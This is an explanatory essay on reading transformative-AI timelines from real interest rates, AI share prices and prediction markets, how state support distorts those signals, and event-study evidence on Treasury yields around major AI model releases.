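# Reading AI timelines from market prices when governments support the companies

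## What a market price can say about AI, and how governments change it

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative artificial intelligence arrives. Most timelines come from surveys of researchers or projections of computing power. Some economists propose to infer them from market prices instead, because investors, unlike most people who publish forecasts, lose money when they are wrong. Long-term interest rates, the valuations of AI companies and the prices of betting contracts all depend in part on what investors expect from AI. They also depend on governments, which issue bonds, sometimes buy them back through their central banks, and are now discussing owning or rescuing AI companies. A price may therefore rise because investors expect more from AI or because they expect more government support.

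Transformative AI means AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival. This wording follows *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) and does not specify how large the effect must be. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines it as AI that raises the growth of world output above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. The paper also cites a good example of a full timeline, a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2050, and a 20 percent chance of arriving only after 2100.

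Forecast dates for AI depend on how the event is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. So it matters which event a price refers to. Bond yields depend on how rich and safe people expect to be, whatever machines can do by then, while the price of a betting contract depends on the event its rules name.

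### How a price carries a forecast

The price of an asset is what investors will pay today for money it may bring them later. They discount that money for the wait and for the risk. In the notation of Andrews and Farboodi, slightly simplified,

V = E[M × Y]

where V is the price, Y is the payment at some future date, and E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. M is the value that investors place today on one extra unit of spending power in each possible future. It is high for futures in which they expect to be poor and low for futures in which they expect to be rich. For a future in which humanity has died out it is zero, since nobody will be there to collect.

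A safe bond is the simplest case, because Y is the same in every future in which people survive. If investors pay $82 now for $100 in ten years, they earn 2 percent a year, which is the bond's yield. If they will pay only $74, the yield is about 3 percent. Price and yield always move in opposite directions. With shares, Y varies too. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) applies the same equation to AI companies and notes that their earnings may rise and fall with the investment cycle and energy prices, so investors want compensation for the risk. Inferring a forecast from a price therefore means solving the equation for at least two unknowns when only the price is known.

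The case for consulting prices rests on the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that a price already incorporates all public information about the asset. If investors could tell that a share would rise a lot next year, they would buy it now, and their buying would push up the price until it was no longer a bargain. Prices can still be wrong under this hypothesis. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concede that "the current price is almost certainly wrong" and maintain only that nobody knows in which direction.

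The evidence that market prices reflect available information is strong over days and weeks but weaker over years. In 1969, Eugene Fama and three colleagues examined share prices around stock splits and found that prices absorbed the news very quickly. Their study helped found the event-study method, which compares price changes around chosen dates with price changes at other times. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013) recounts how Robert Shiller showed in 1981 that share prices swing much more than later dividends can justify, and that poor returns tend to follow high prices. Economists still disagree about whether this reflects error or a changing appetite for risk, partly because every test of efficiency also assumes a model of what the correct price would be. If bond yields are low, investors may not expect transformative AI, or the model linking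 yields to AI may be wrong. AI timelines also run over years and decades, where the case for efficiency is weakest.

A reader of the post by Chow and colleagues objected that prices aggregate the thinking of traders, so if no trading firm includes a probability of transformative AI in its spreadsheets, the price of a thirty-year bond cannot reflect one. Another reader replied that people have a large incentive to look for probabilities they are ignoring. The objection is somewhat weaker now. By 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, the largest technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, and few bond traders can have missed it, though they may not connect it to thirty-year yields.

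### Three kinds of signal

Interest rates are the broadest signal. People who expect to be far richer or dead in twenty years have little reason to save today, so savings become scarce and borrowers have to offer higher rates. The relevant rate is the real yield, the annual return on a bond after expected inflation. Analysts read it from TIPS, US Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and measure its movements in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Long yields also include a term premium, the extra yield investors demand for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones, which can change without any news about growth or survival. Whether AI would raise or lower rates is also disputed. In Caleb Maresca's model, reported in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI speeds up growth and lowers rates.

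Company valuations are more closely tied to the technology but harder to interpret. Reverse valuation solves for the future revenue or probability of success that would justify today's price. But a share's price depends on M as well as Y. Faster growth may raise a company's profits but also make investors discount them more heavily, and Chow and colleagues show that the net effect can raise or lower the share price. Fear of extinction would lower share prices while hope of abundance might raise them, so the two can cancel out. Chen (2026) argues in *Hedging the Singularity* that investors who fear AI will displace their own consumption may pay a premium for AI shares as insurance, so a high price need not mean that they think success is likely.

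A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 30 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 30 percent. The main advantage is that reading the probability from the price requires no model of saving or profit. But a bet on a distant event ties up the bettor's money until someone can settle it, and so few people trade these contracts that a rich participant can move the price. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the rules must name something a referee can check. Such events tend to be narrower and easier to achieve than transformative AI, so the dates implied for it are probably too early.

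### Six ways state support enters a price

State support is any government action that changes what investors in a company or bond expect to receive, whether through guarantees, purchases, subsidies or ownership stakes. *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) models it by splitting a company's cash flow into what the business earns and what the government adds or removes. Traders price the sum of the two, even before the government acts. Speculation about what the US government would do largely drove trading in Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Citigroup and General Motors in the weeks before it announced support for them.

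When a government covers losses on an asset, the asset's price rises. Sometimes a contract commits the government to do this, but often there is only an implicit guarantee, meaning that investors expect a rescue that no law or contract promises. Lenders tend to gain more than shareholders, because a rescue may repay lenders in full and leave shareholders with little. The effect is therefore usually clearest in the spread, which is the yield on a risky bond minus the yield on a comparable government bond. A guarantee narrows the spread, so someone who overlooks it will overestimate how safe investors think the AI business is.

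A government can raise an asset's price by buying it, even if the asset's future payments don't change, because the remaining holders accept a lower return. The effect on an AI forecast depends on the asset. Official purchases of AI shares make transformative AI look nearer. Official purchases of government bonds lower yields, which makes transformative AI look further off under the standard interest-rate argument. A government that bought both would push the two forecasts in opposite directions.

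Subsidies on output, such as a payment per unit sold, a tax credit or a loan below the market rate, raise a company's earnings and therefore its share price for as long as investors expect them to last, so the bias is again upward. But subsidies can lower share prices if they fund new competitors, because supply then grows, the product gets cheaper and profits shrink. Shares in the companies that make a technology may therefore collapse while the technology spreads faster than forecast, and an observer who looks only at the shares will mistake this for pessimism about the technology.

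Governments also take part of the gains, through windfall taxes, price caps, cheaply acquired stakes or nationalisation. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists the nationalisation of windfall profits among the forces that could hold down AI-related asset prices. This downward bias probably grows with a company's success. The more an AI company dominates the economy, the stronger the political case for taking its profits, and the less its shareholders can count on keeping. Share prices would then understate the very outcomes that matter to a forecaster of transformative AI.

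A government that withholds information keeps prices too low if it is classifying a breakthrough and too high if it is hiding a failure. Secrecy sometimes fails, though. Chow and colleagues retell the story of Armen Alchian, an economist at the research organisation RAND, who noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen 461 percent after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, while those of producers of radioactive metals had stayed flat. He correctly deduced that the bomb contained lithium, which was secret, and RAND's leadership suppressed his paper. This is only one case, and it involved a material that bomb-makers had to buy, whereas an algorithm developed inside a laboratory may leave no similar evidence in the market.

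What the government discloses also affects how informative prices are. In Bond and Goldstein's model, when a government that rescues weak companies publishes what it knows about their condition, prices become less informative because traders gain less from their own research. If it publishes its policy aims, prices become more informative because traders face less uncertainty and trade more boldly on what they know.

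### Three kinds of damage

Suppose a share will be worth $100 in five years if an AI company succeeds and nothing if it fails. If we ignore discounting for time and risk, a price of $40 implies a 40 percent chance of success. Now suppose the government will also pay a subsidy worth $15 a share whether or not the company succeeds. If the price is still $40, the business accounts for only $25 of it, and the implied chance of success is 25 percent. Anyone who knows the size of the subsidy can subtract it from the price. Changes in the price need no correction, because each extra percentage point in the chance of success still adds a dollar.

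A guarantee, by contrast, weakens the price's response to news. If the government pays $20 a share only when the company fails, a 25 percent chance of success again gives a price of $40, made up of $25 from success and $15 from the guarantee. But an extra percentage point in the chance of success now adds only 80 cents, because a company that succeeds forfeits the payment. With a guarantee of $90, an extra point adds 10 cents. In principle an observer can scale the movements back up, but a ten-cent change is hard to detect in a price that also moves by a dollar or two whenever a fund sells shares to raise cash.

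Economists use the term price informativeness for how well a price predicts the later earnings or events it should reflect. Bond and Goldstein measure it as the effect of the company's underlying condition on the price, divided by the effect of noise. By that measure, a price that responds less to the company's condition is just as informative if the noise shrinks in proportion. In their model, rescues need not make prices less informative. When a government supports weak companies based on its own information, traders face less risk and bet more heavily on what they know. This benefit fades if officials base rescues on the share price, because a rescue then offsets only the bad news already in the price and leaves traders exposed to the rest.

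In the worst case, the price tracks the government instead of the business. In the example of the $90 guarantee, if investors see only a 50 percent chance of rescue and the chance of success is still 25 percent, a ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of rescue adds $6.75 to the share price. The same rise in the chance of success adds $5.50, so a trader with time to study only one of the two might sensibly study the chance of rescue.

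*China's Model of Managing the Financial System* (Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong, 2020) models that choice. In the model, the government trades to calm the market, but its trades contain some random error. Each investor can pay attention either to the asset's true value or to the government's error. Investors who plan to sell soon care mostly about what the next buyers will be watching, so their choices reinforce one another. If intervention is heavy enough, all investors watch the government instead of researching the asset. This result depends heavily on the assumption that investors are short-term, which was chosen to fit China's speculative markets, and it may be less likely in markets where investors hold assets for longer.

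Subtracting or rescaling can't correct a price of this kind, because the price never contained the information. Such a price is also hard to recognise from outside. In the model, investors may study either the asset or the government when intervention is in a middle range, and the price fluctuates less when they study the government.

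## Long-term real interest rates as a forecast of AI

The best-known proposal for reading AI timelines from market prices uses government bonds. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish published it in January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI within thirty years, long-term real interest rates would be several percentage points higher than they were. The post became an academic paper that November, with a title that referred to asset pricing in general. By December 2024, the date of the abstract in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), the title referred only to real interest rates. The latest version, from June 2026, makes the same central argument, according to Andrews and Farboodi's summary.

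### Why both growth and extinction raise the real rate

Suppose a saver can either spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at the real rate r. Spending it brings a satisfaction of u′(C₀), where C₀ is the saver's consumption today and u′ is the satisfaction from one extra dollar. Lending it brings 1 + r dollars next year, when consumption will be C₁. The saver discounts those dollars for impatience, at a rate ρ, and for the chance δ that humanity dies out during the year. Rates settle where the saver gains nothing by switching from one option to the other:

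u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × (1 − δ) × e^(−ρ) × u′(C₁)

An extra dollar means less to the rich than to the poor. Economists usually write this as u′(C) = C^(−γ), where γ measures the aversion to uneven consumption. If γ is 1, a case that economists call log utility, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. When consumption grows at a rate g, the satisfaction from an extra dollar shrinks by a factor of e^(−γg) each year. Substituting that into the equation and taking logarithms gives

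r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

The real rate equals impatience, plus growth multiplied by aversion to uneven consumption, plus the annual risk of extinction. Chow and colleagues use the same formula but count the risk of extinction as part of impatience. AI that makes people rich raises growth, and AI that may kill them raises the risk of extinction, so either prospect raises the real rate. With impatience of 1 percent and log utility, an increase in growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise the rate from 3 to 31 percent. Real rates in the post's data never exceeded 5 percent.

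### Converting a yield into a probability

The formula assumes that everyone knows the future path of growth. When they don't, a bond's price is an average over the possible futures, and the yield rises much less than the formula suggests.

Here is an illustration, with invented numbers. Impatience is 1 percent, utility is logarithmic, and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, but with probability p growth jumps to 30 percent in year 10 and stays there. (All rates compound continuously.) A bond pays one dollar in year 30. Without AI, people will by then consume 1.8 times as much as today, and the promised dollar is worth about 41 cents now. With AI they will consume about 490 times as much, and the promised dollar is worth 0.15 cents. The price is therefore

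price = (1 − p) × $0.407 + p × $0.0015

and the yield is −ln(price)/30.

| Chance of 30 percent growth from year 10 | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

The second term in the price is so small that it hardly matters. Dropping it leaves the price without AI multiplied by 1 − p, which means that

rise in the 30-year yield ≈ −ln(1 − p)/30

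The rule is exact for extinction, because the bond is then worth nothing. Inverting the rule converts a rise in the yield into a probability: p ≈ 1 − e^(−30 × rise). If the yield is half a percentage point too high for an unrelated reason, an observer who starts from zero will infer a 14 percent chance of transformative AI that investors don't believe in. An error of one percentage point produces a 26 percent chance.

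The rule's estimate is also close to that of the more detailed model in the post. Chow and colleagues smoothed Ajeya Cotra's forecast into a 2 percent chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052. They assumed that its arrival would lead to extinction 15 percent of the time and to 30 percent growth otherwise. Over thirty years, the annual chances combine to about 63 percent, for which the rule gives a rise of 3.3 points. The post's model gives a rise of 3.1 points, from 2.8 percent without AI to 5.9 percent with it. The rule overshoots slightly because people have little time to get rich if AI arrives just before the bond matures.

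A high yield doesn't show whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe. The paper's predicted yield rises only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent as the share of AI arrivals that end in extinction goes from zero to 100 percent. It is also hard to tell from the yield whether investors see a small chance of an enormous boom or a larger chance of a modest one. In the illustration, a 20 percent chance of 5 percent growth from year 10 adds 0.3 points to the yield, about as much as a 9 percent chance of 30 percent growth. Halperin accepts this limit in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), where he calls 5 percent growth "astounding" but says it would be hard to infer from interest rates.

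### Evidence that real rates follow growth

Several earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues blame how those studies measured real rates. Most took ordinary bond yields and subtracted expected inflation, which they estimated from past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have put expected inflation in the United States near 3.7 percent, while professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent.

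They used two better measures: the yield on inflation-linked bonds, which needs no inflation forecast, and the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds minus the inflation that professional forecasters expected. The forecaster surveys covered 89 countries, so they could calculate the second measure for many more countries than the first. They subtracted an estimate of government default risk from both, then compared real rates with the growth that forecasters expected over the next ten years. With inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In the larger sample the figure was only 0.2, perhaps because inflation and default risk are hard to measure in poorer countries. Using five-year changes instead of levels gave estimates from 0.4 to 0.9. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields also preceded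 faster growth over the following decade, but this evidence is much weaker than the number of data points suggests because the periods overlap and there are only four countries.

The direction of the relationship supports the formula, but it is less clear from these comparisons whether growth expectations cause the change in rates. The November 2023 paper had an unfinished section on causal evidence, which was to use announcements of new patents. The December 2024 abstract states more firmly that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term rates.

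Nobody in the sample expected growth anywhere near 30 percent, so applying the results to transformative AI requires a long extrapolation. The illustration changes little, though, if γ is 0.5, which is close to the average of the paper's estimates. A 20 percent chance of AI would then raise the yield by 0.69 points instead of 0.74, because a dollar would still be worth very little to people who had become so rich. Noise is a bigger problem than extrapolation, because expected growth accounted for at most 27 percent of the variation in real rates between countries and years, and at most 10 percent of the variation in their changes. Whatever causes the rest could easily add or subtract half a point.

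### What the low rates of 2022 and 2023 ruled out

The US 30-year real yield was below zero in March 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next thirty to fifty years or investors were badly underestimating it. They were most confident that investors did not expect it soon. In their model, a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2027, with the same yearly chance afterwards, would have added 13 percentage points to the 30-year yield, and a 50 percent chance by 2032 would have added 6.5. Noise could not plausibly hide effects that large, so this part of the argument is strong if savers behave as the model assumes.

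*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* went further, arguing that a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent in May 2023 was "utterly at odds" with such AI arriving within twenty years. But under the formula, a one-year rate depends on the growth people expect over the next year, so it can be low even if everyone is certain of a boom in year 15.

Intermediate probabilities are much harder to rule out. The post's model predicts a yield of 2.8 percent when AI has no chance of arriving, but the actual yield was 1.6 percent. Under the rule, that 1.2-point shortfall implies a probability of minus 43 percent. The post argues that simple models are known to overpredict the level of rates, and that what matters is the three-point gap between the model's results with and without AI. That is reasonable, but nobody knows what the yield would have been without AI, which an observer would need to know to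 measure the gap in the real world.

Other yields from the period confirm that real rates reflected something besides expected growth. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4 percent. With impatience of 1 percent and log utility, this would imply that investors expected consumption to shrink by 3.4 percent a year for fifty years. At the end of 2022, ten-year real yields were 1.6 percent in the United States and −0.2 percent in Britain, although both countries faced the same risk of extinction and would probably have shared in any boom. During 2022 the US 30-year real yield rose by two percentage points, which under the rule could represent a 45-point increase in the probability of AI. The authors thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes. They were probably right, but similar explanations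 could lead an observer to dismiss a rise that AI did cause.

Halperin still held this view in March 2026, when the yield had reached 2.75 percent. He described the argument as a "simple gut check" that rules out growth of 10 or 30 percent in the near future.

### Whether traders would correct the price

If investors are underestimating AI, someone should be able to profit from their mistake. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in long-term yields would cost private holders of US Treasuries about $1 trillion, and anyone who had bet against the bonds would gain accordingly. Some readers of their post doubted that many traders could benefit, because they couldn't spend the winnings if AI killed everyone and wouldn't need them if it made everyone rich.

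The authors reply that traders don't have to wait for AI itself, because bond prices would fall as soon as other investors came to expect it. A fund holding inflation-linked bonds with an average life of twenty years would lose roughly 60 percent of its value if yields rose by three percentage points, and a trader who had bet against it could take the profit while money was still useful. The authors concede that the bet could fail if yields fell first and forced the trader to abandon it, or if AI killed everyone before the market reacted.

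They also argue that borrowing can pay off even if the market never reacts. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5. This works in principle, but few people can borrow at close to the government's rate, and their loans are tiny compared with a $17 trillion market. Trading would probably correct the price if AI were a few years away and evidence were accumulating in public. But a trader who is right twenty years early may run out of money or clients before anyone else agrees, so a thirty-year yield could stay wrong for a long time.

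### Whether savers would behave as the formula assumes

People who fear extinction have reason to save less, because saved money is useful only if humanity survives. One reader doubted this, arguing that people should plan for the future in which they survive, just as a losing card player does best to assume that the right card will still come, since no other assumption offers any chance of winning. The analogy fails because money spent today brings satisfaction whether or not humanity survives.

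There is some evidence that people respond to the risk of death in this way. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, Malawians who learned that they had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around sixty years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies all concern individuals, whose families and societies will outlive them. Evidence on shared risks is scarce and confused. The post reports that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less. The November 2023 paper reports that they saved more, but this is probably an error, since the paper offers the finding as support for the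 theory. If investors ignored extinction, yields would not reflect that risk, but they would still respond to the chance of a boom, which makes up 85 percent of the AI scenarios in the post's baseline.

Nicholas Decker raises a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). He points out that growth brings better and entirely new goods as well as more of the existing ones. Television sets, for example, improved enormously as they became cheaper. If a dollar will buy far better things in twenty years, people may want to save more for then, and rates could fall. Chow and colleagues accept this logic. They cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. In that case, a boom would leave rates unchanged, and only the fear of extinction would raise them.

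New goods would cancel the effect in the illustration only if someone with 490 times today's consumption valued an extra dollar as much as people do now. A treatment that extended life by decades might keep an extra dollar that valuable if its price stayed high, but more televisions would not. New goods have accounted for much of the growth of the past thirty years, and real rates still rose with expected growth in the paper's data, so this objection probably weakens the signal without reversing it.

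Stagnation matters more than the post suggests. In the post, Cotra's timelines still raise the 30-year yield by 2.1 percentage points when there is a 20 percent chance that growth falls to zero by 2053. But those timelines imply a 63 percent chance of AI, and the result changes if that chance is smaller. In the illustration, if investors see a 20 percent chance of AI and a 35 percent chance that growth stops in year 10, the yield is 3.1 percent, almost exactly what it would be if they expected nothing unusual. A reader of the post noted that the philosopher William MacAskill gives long-term stagnation a 35 percent chance, although he doesn't expect it to begin within ten years. Few bond investors are likely to be that pessimistic, but even a moderate fear of stagnation can keep moderate hopes for AI from showing up in yields.

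Uncertainty lowers rates in a similar way, because people save as a precaution against bad outcomes. If growth varies around its average in the familiar bell-curve pattern, the formula gains a term:

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ − ½γ² × (variance of growth)

The table above already includes some of this effect. With a 50 percent chance of AI, the average of the yields with and without it is 12.3 percent, but the actual yield is 5.3 percent, because investors value the bond mostly for the future in which AI doesn't arrive and they still need the money. The table leaves out the possibility that AI makes savers poorer without killing them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of the boom and a 10 percent chance that AI leaves the typical saver with half of today's consumption in year 30. The yield then falls to 2.8 percent, lower than if AI had no chance of arriving, even though the boom is twice as likely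 as the fall in consumption.

### Who receives the gains

Whether AI could impoverish savers in this way depends on how its gains are distributed. Chow and colleagues gave two reasons not to worry much that only a Silicon Valley elite would benefit. First, wealthy investors have more influence on asset prices, so the elite's own reluctance to save would push up rates. Second, they argued that growth of 30 percent a year would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy. The second reason is weaker, because output can grow very fast while wages fall if machines do the work.

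*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over all human labour and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when AI arrives, and a parameter λ sets how strongly. If λ is 0, every household receives an equal share and the model reduces to Chow and colleagues' model without extinction. If λ is 1, shares are proportional to wealth, so a household that is 10 percent richer than another controls 10 percent more AI labour.

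Households then compete to be rich when AI arrives. The interest rate on bonds rises far above the return on capital itself, even though one would expect the extra saving to lower it. In the model, only physical capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour, so anyone who lends money gives up a chance to buy capital and demands compensation for it. The competition is also futile, since all households save more and none gets ahead.

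| Timeline and strength of competition | 1-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, no competition (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra, shares proportional to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus, no competition (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus, shares proportional to wealth (λ = 1) | 16.3% | 12.5% |

Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected AI sooner than Cotra did. In this model, the one-year rate rises more the sooner households expect AI, because a household that lends for a year might still have its money tied up when AI arrives. If the model were right, the low rates of 2023 would be even stronger evidence against short timelines, and one-year rates would be informative after all.

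The model's numbers are hard to believe, however. Households begin by saving about 80 percent of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme. They also all hold the same beliefs, taken from people who follow AI closely. The mechanism may well be real, but it would be much weaker in a world where most people have never thought about their future share of AI labour and couldn't save 80 percent of their income.

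In 2026 Maresca published a second model, which reaches the opposite conclusion. In this model, some households live on wages and can't invest in shares. The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher* explains that as these households come to expect AI to replace them, they save in "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", and they can save only in the safe bond. According to the abstract that Marginal Revolution published, the safe rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, and the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20. Yields fall slightly at every maturity.

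Maresca sees no contradiction and says that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range is uncomfortably wide for a forecaster. The second result requires that people with few or no shares set the price of safe bonds, which is only partly true, since pension funds and wealthy households own plenty of shares and bonds. But even a partial reversal would undermine the forecast. If frightened workers offset half of the rise in yields that optimistic shareholders cause, a yield that seems to imply a 20 percent chance of AI would reflect a chance of about 36 percent.

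### Whether bonds are safer from state support than shares

State support for AI companies distorts bond yields much less than share prices, because it changes what the companies' investors receive but not what a Treasury bond pays. Reading yields doesn't require knowing which company will win, whether the public can buy its shares or whether it will keep its profits. Chow and colleagues cite all three as problems with share prices, noting that OpenAI was not publicly traded, had promised to cap its profits and, like any company that built transformative AI, might be nationalised. If a government seized the winning company and shared out the profits, the shares could become worthless, but people would still be richer and yields should still rise. The hedging premium in Chen's model, which can make AI shares expensive when investors are afraid, doesn't apply to ordinary bonds either.

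The government is the borrower, so its own finances affect the yield on its bonds. Heavy borrowing raises yields, which makes AI look nearer. The real rate that investors expect in the long run has risen by one percentage point since 2020. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) attributes about a fifth of that rise to news about government budgets and none of it to news about AI. If that fifth of a point carried over to the 30-year yield, it would look like a 6 percent chance of AI. The effect can also go the other way. Andrews and Farboodi mention a theory that good news about AI lowers yields by improving the government's expected tax revenue and making its debt safer. A central bank that bought enough bonds to lower the 30-year yield by a quarter of a point could hide a 7 percent chance of AI, and one that fixed the yield would remove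 the signal.

Expected redistribution can matter even more. In Maresca's 2025 model, λ would be 0 if a government gave every household an AI worker to replace its lost labour. With Metaculus timelines, that policy would cut the one-year rate from 16.3 to 3.1 percent without changing anyone's forecast of the technology. In the 2026 model, the same policy would probably raise the safe rate, since workers would no longer have to save out of fear. Governments largely decide which households gain, and bond yields depend on that rather than on which company wins.

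## What bond yields did when new AI models were released

Changes in bond yields are easier to interpret than their level, because an observer doesn't need to know what the yield would be without AI. Andrews and Farboodi ran an event study on US government bonds and found that yields fell when new AI models came out. Under the interest-rate formula, that fall would suggest that investors had become less hopeful about growth or less afraid of extinction. Several economists have since proposed that the fall could be a sign of optimism. In one of these explanations, it reflects how much of the gain from AI investors expect the US government to collect in taxes.

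### How the study worked

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because their models appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from different chatbots. Sixteen of the dates fall in 2025.

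For each release, the study measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before to 15 after, and again from 30 before to 30 after. Both periods begin before the release because outsiders often see a model before the public does. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, received GPT-4.5 a week early. On average, yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, when most investors could not have known much about the model. Leaks may explain this, but so might other news that happened to arrive at the same time.

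The windows overlap heavily, because thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days and the whole period had only about 800. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that estimates the typical change in yields on each day relative to a release, and adds the effects together when a day falls in several windows.

Two main tests check whether chance could explain the result. The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, and counts how often the random dates produce a change as large as the real one. The time-shift test keeps the release dates but slides the yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, which preserves any pattern in the timing of releases. This test needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

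Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. For ten-year Treasuries, the permutation test gives a p-value below 0.01 with the 15-day window and 0.04 with the 30-day window. But testing many maturities of two types of bond will produce some low p-values by chance. The table shows p-values corrected for this, first for all releases and then for two groups of them based on Metaculus forecasts.

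| Releases | Days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the forecast date nearer | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 that brought the forecast date nearer | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 that moved the forecast date back | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 that moved the forecast date back | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

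The evidence that yields fell is fairly good with the 15-day window and weak with the 30-day window, the paper's main one. The result doesn't depend on any single release, although removing certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant. It also holds after controlling for economic surprises and stock-market volatility. At long maturities, the falls around the 17 releases are still unusual when compared with random dates drawn only from Federal Reserve meetings, Treasury auctions or technology conferences.

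Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the companies, moved consistently around the releases. It would be odd for AI news to affect government bonds but not Nvidia. However, Nvidia's share price is so volatile that an average rise of a few percent could easily go unnoticed.

### Why the falls are a puzzle

Andrews and Farboodi classified each release by how the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI changed over the 15 trading days on either side. To count as general AI, a single system must be able to pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The forecast date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases for which it moved earlier.

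The interest-rate formula predicts the opposite, because expecting either a boom or a catastrophe sooner would raise yields. Investors might have concluded that AI would be safer or less lucrative than they had thought, but that would be strange just as forecasters were predicting it would arrive earlier.

It is also odd that yields didn't rise around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were also good news about AI, but less so. On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases and 0.5 points around the 13. Their explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it rests on a few releases in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was above 95 percent from late 2023 onwards and had little room to rise.

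The split may not be reliable. With the 15-day window, yields fell most around the releases that brought the forecast date forward most, and the rank correlation for ten-year TIPS was 0.61. With the 30-day window, that correlation was 0.22, and the corrected p-value for the whole set of correlations rose from 0.003 to 0.441. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, split a different sample of releases in the same way and found no meaningful difference between the groups.

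### What changed from the 2025 version

The first version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) in *Pricing Transformative AI*, concluded that new models had led investors to expect less growth, a lower risk of extinction, or both. The next version took the current title and focused on 2023 and 2024. MIT Sloan reported that it covered 15 release dates from five companies, including the Chinese company DeepSeek. Björkegren calculates that the 2025 estimates implied a total fall of 1.5 percentage points in long-term Treasury yields, which averaged about 4.25 percent.

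The 2026 version has twice as many dates and leaves out DeepSeek. Adding 14 releases by DeepSeek and Meta weakens the result but doesn't reverse it. The new version also adds a split by Metaculus forecast, and its regression follows Björkegren's. The conclusion is more cautious, as the abstract no longer mentions lower growth expectations and says only that investors "may take seriously the possibility of transformative impacts from AI".

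### What the simplest model implies

The paper still calculates what the falls would mean if the standard formula were correct. It uses forward rates, the rates investors can lock in today for lending that starts in the future. If the ten-year yield is 2 percent and the twenty-year yield is 2.5 percent, the forward rate for the second decade is about 3 percent. Forward rates starting in year 10 leave out the years before AI is likely to affect growth.

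Andrews and Farboodi took the average change in these rates around releases and subtracted the average change around all dates, to remove the influence of everything unrelated to AI. Under the model's assumptions, what remains is

change in forward rate ≈ γ × Δg + Δδ − ½γ² × n × Δσ²

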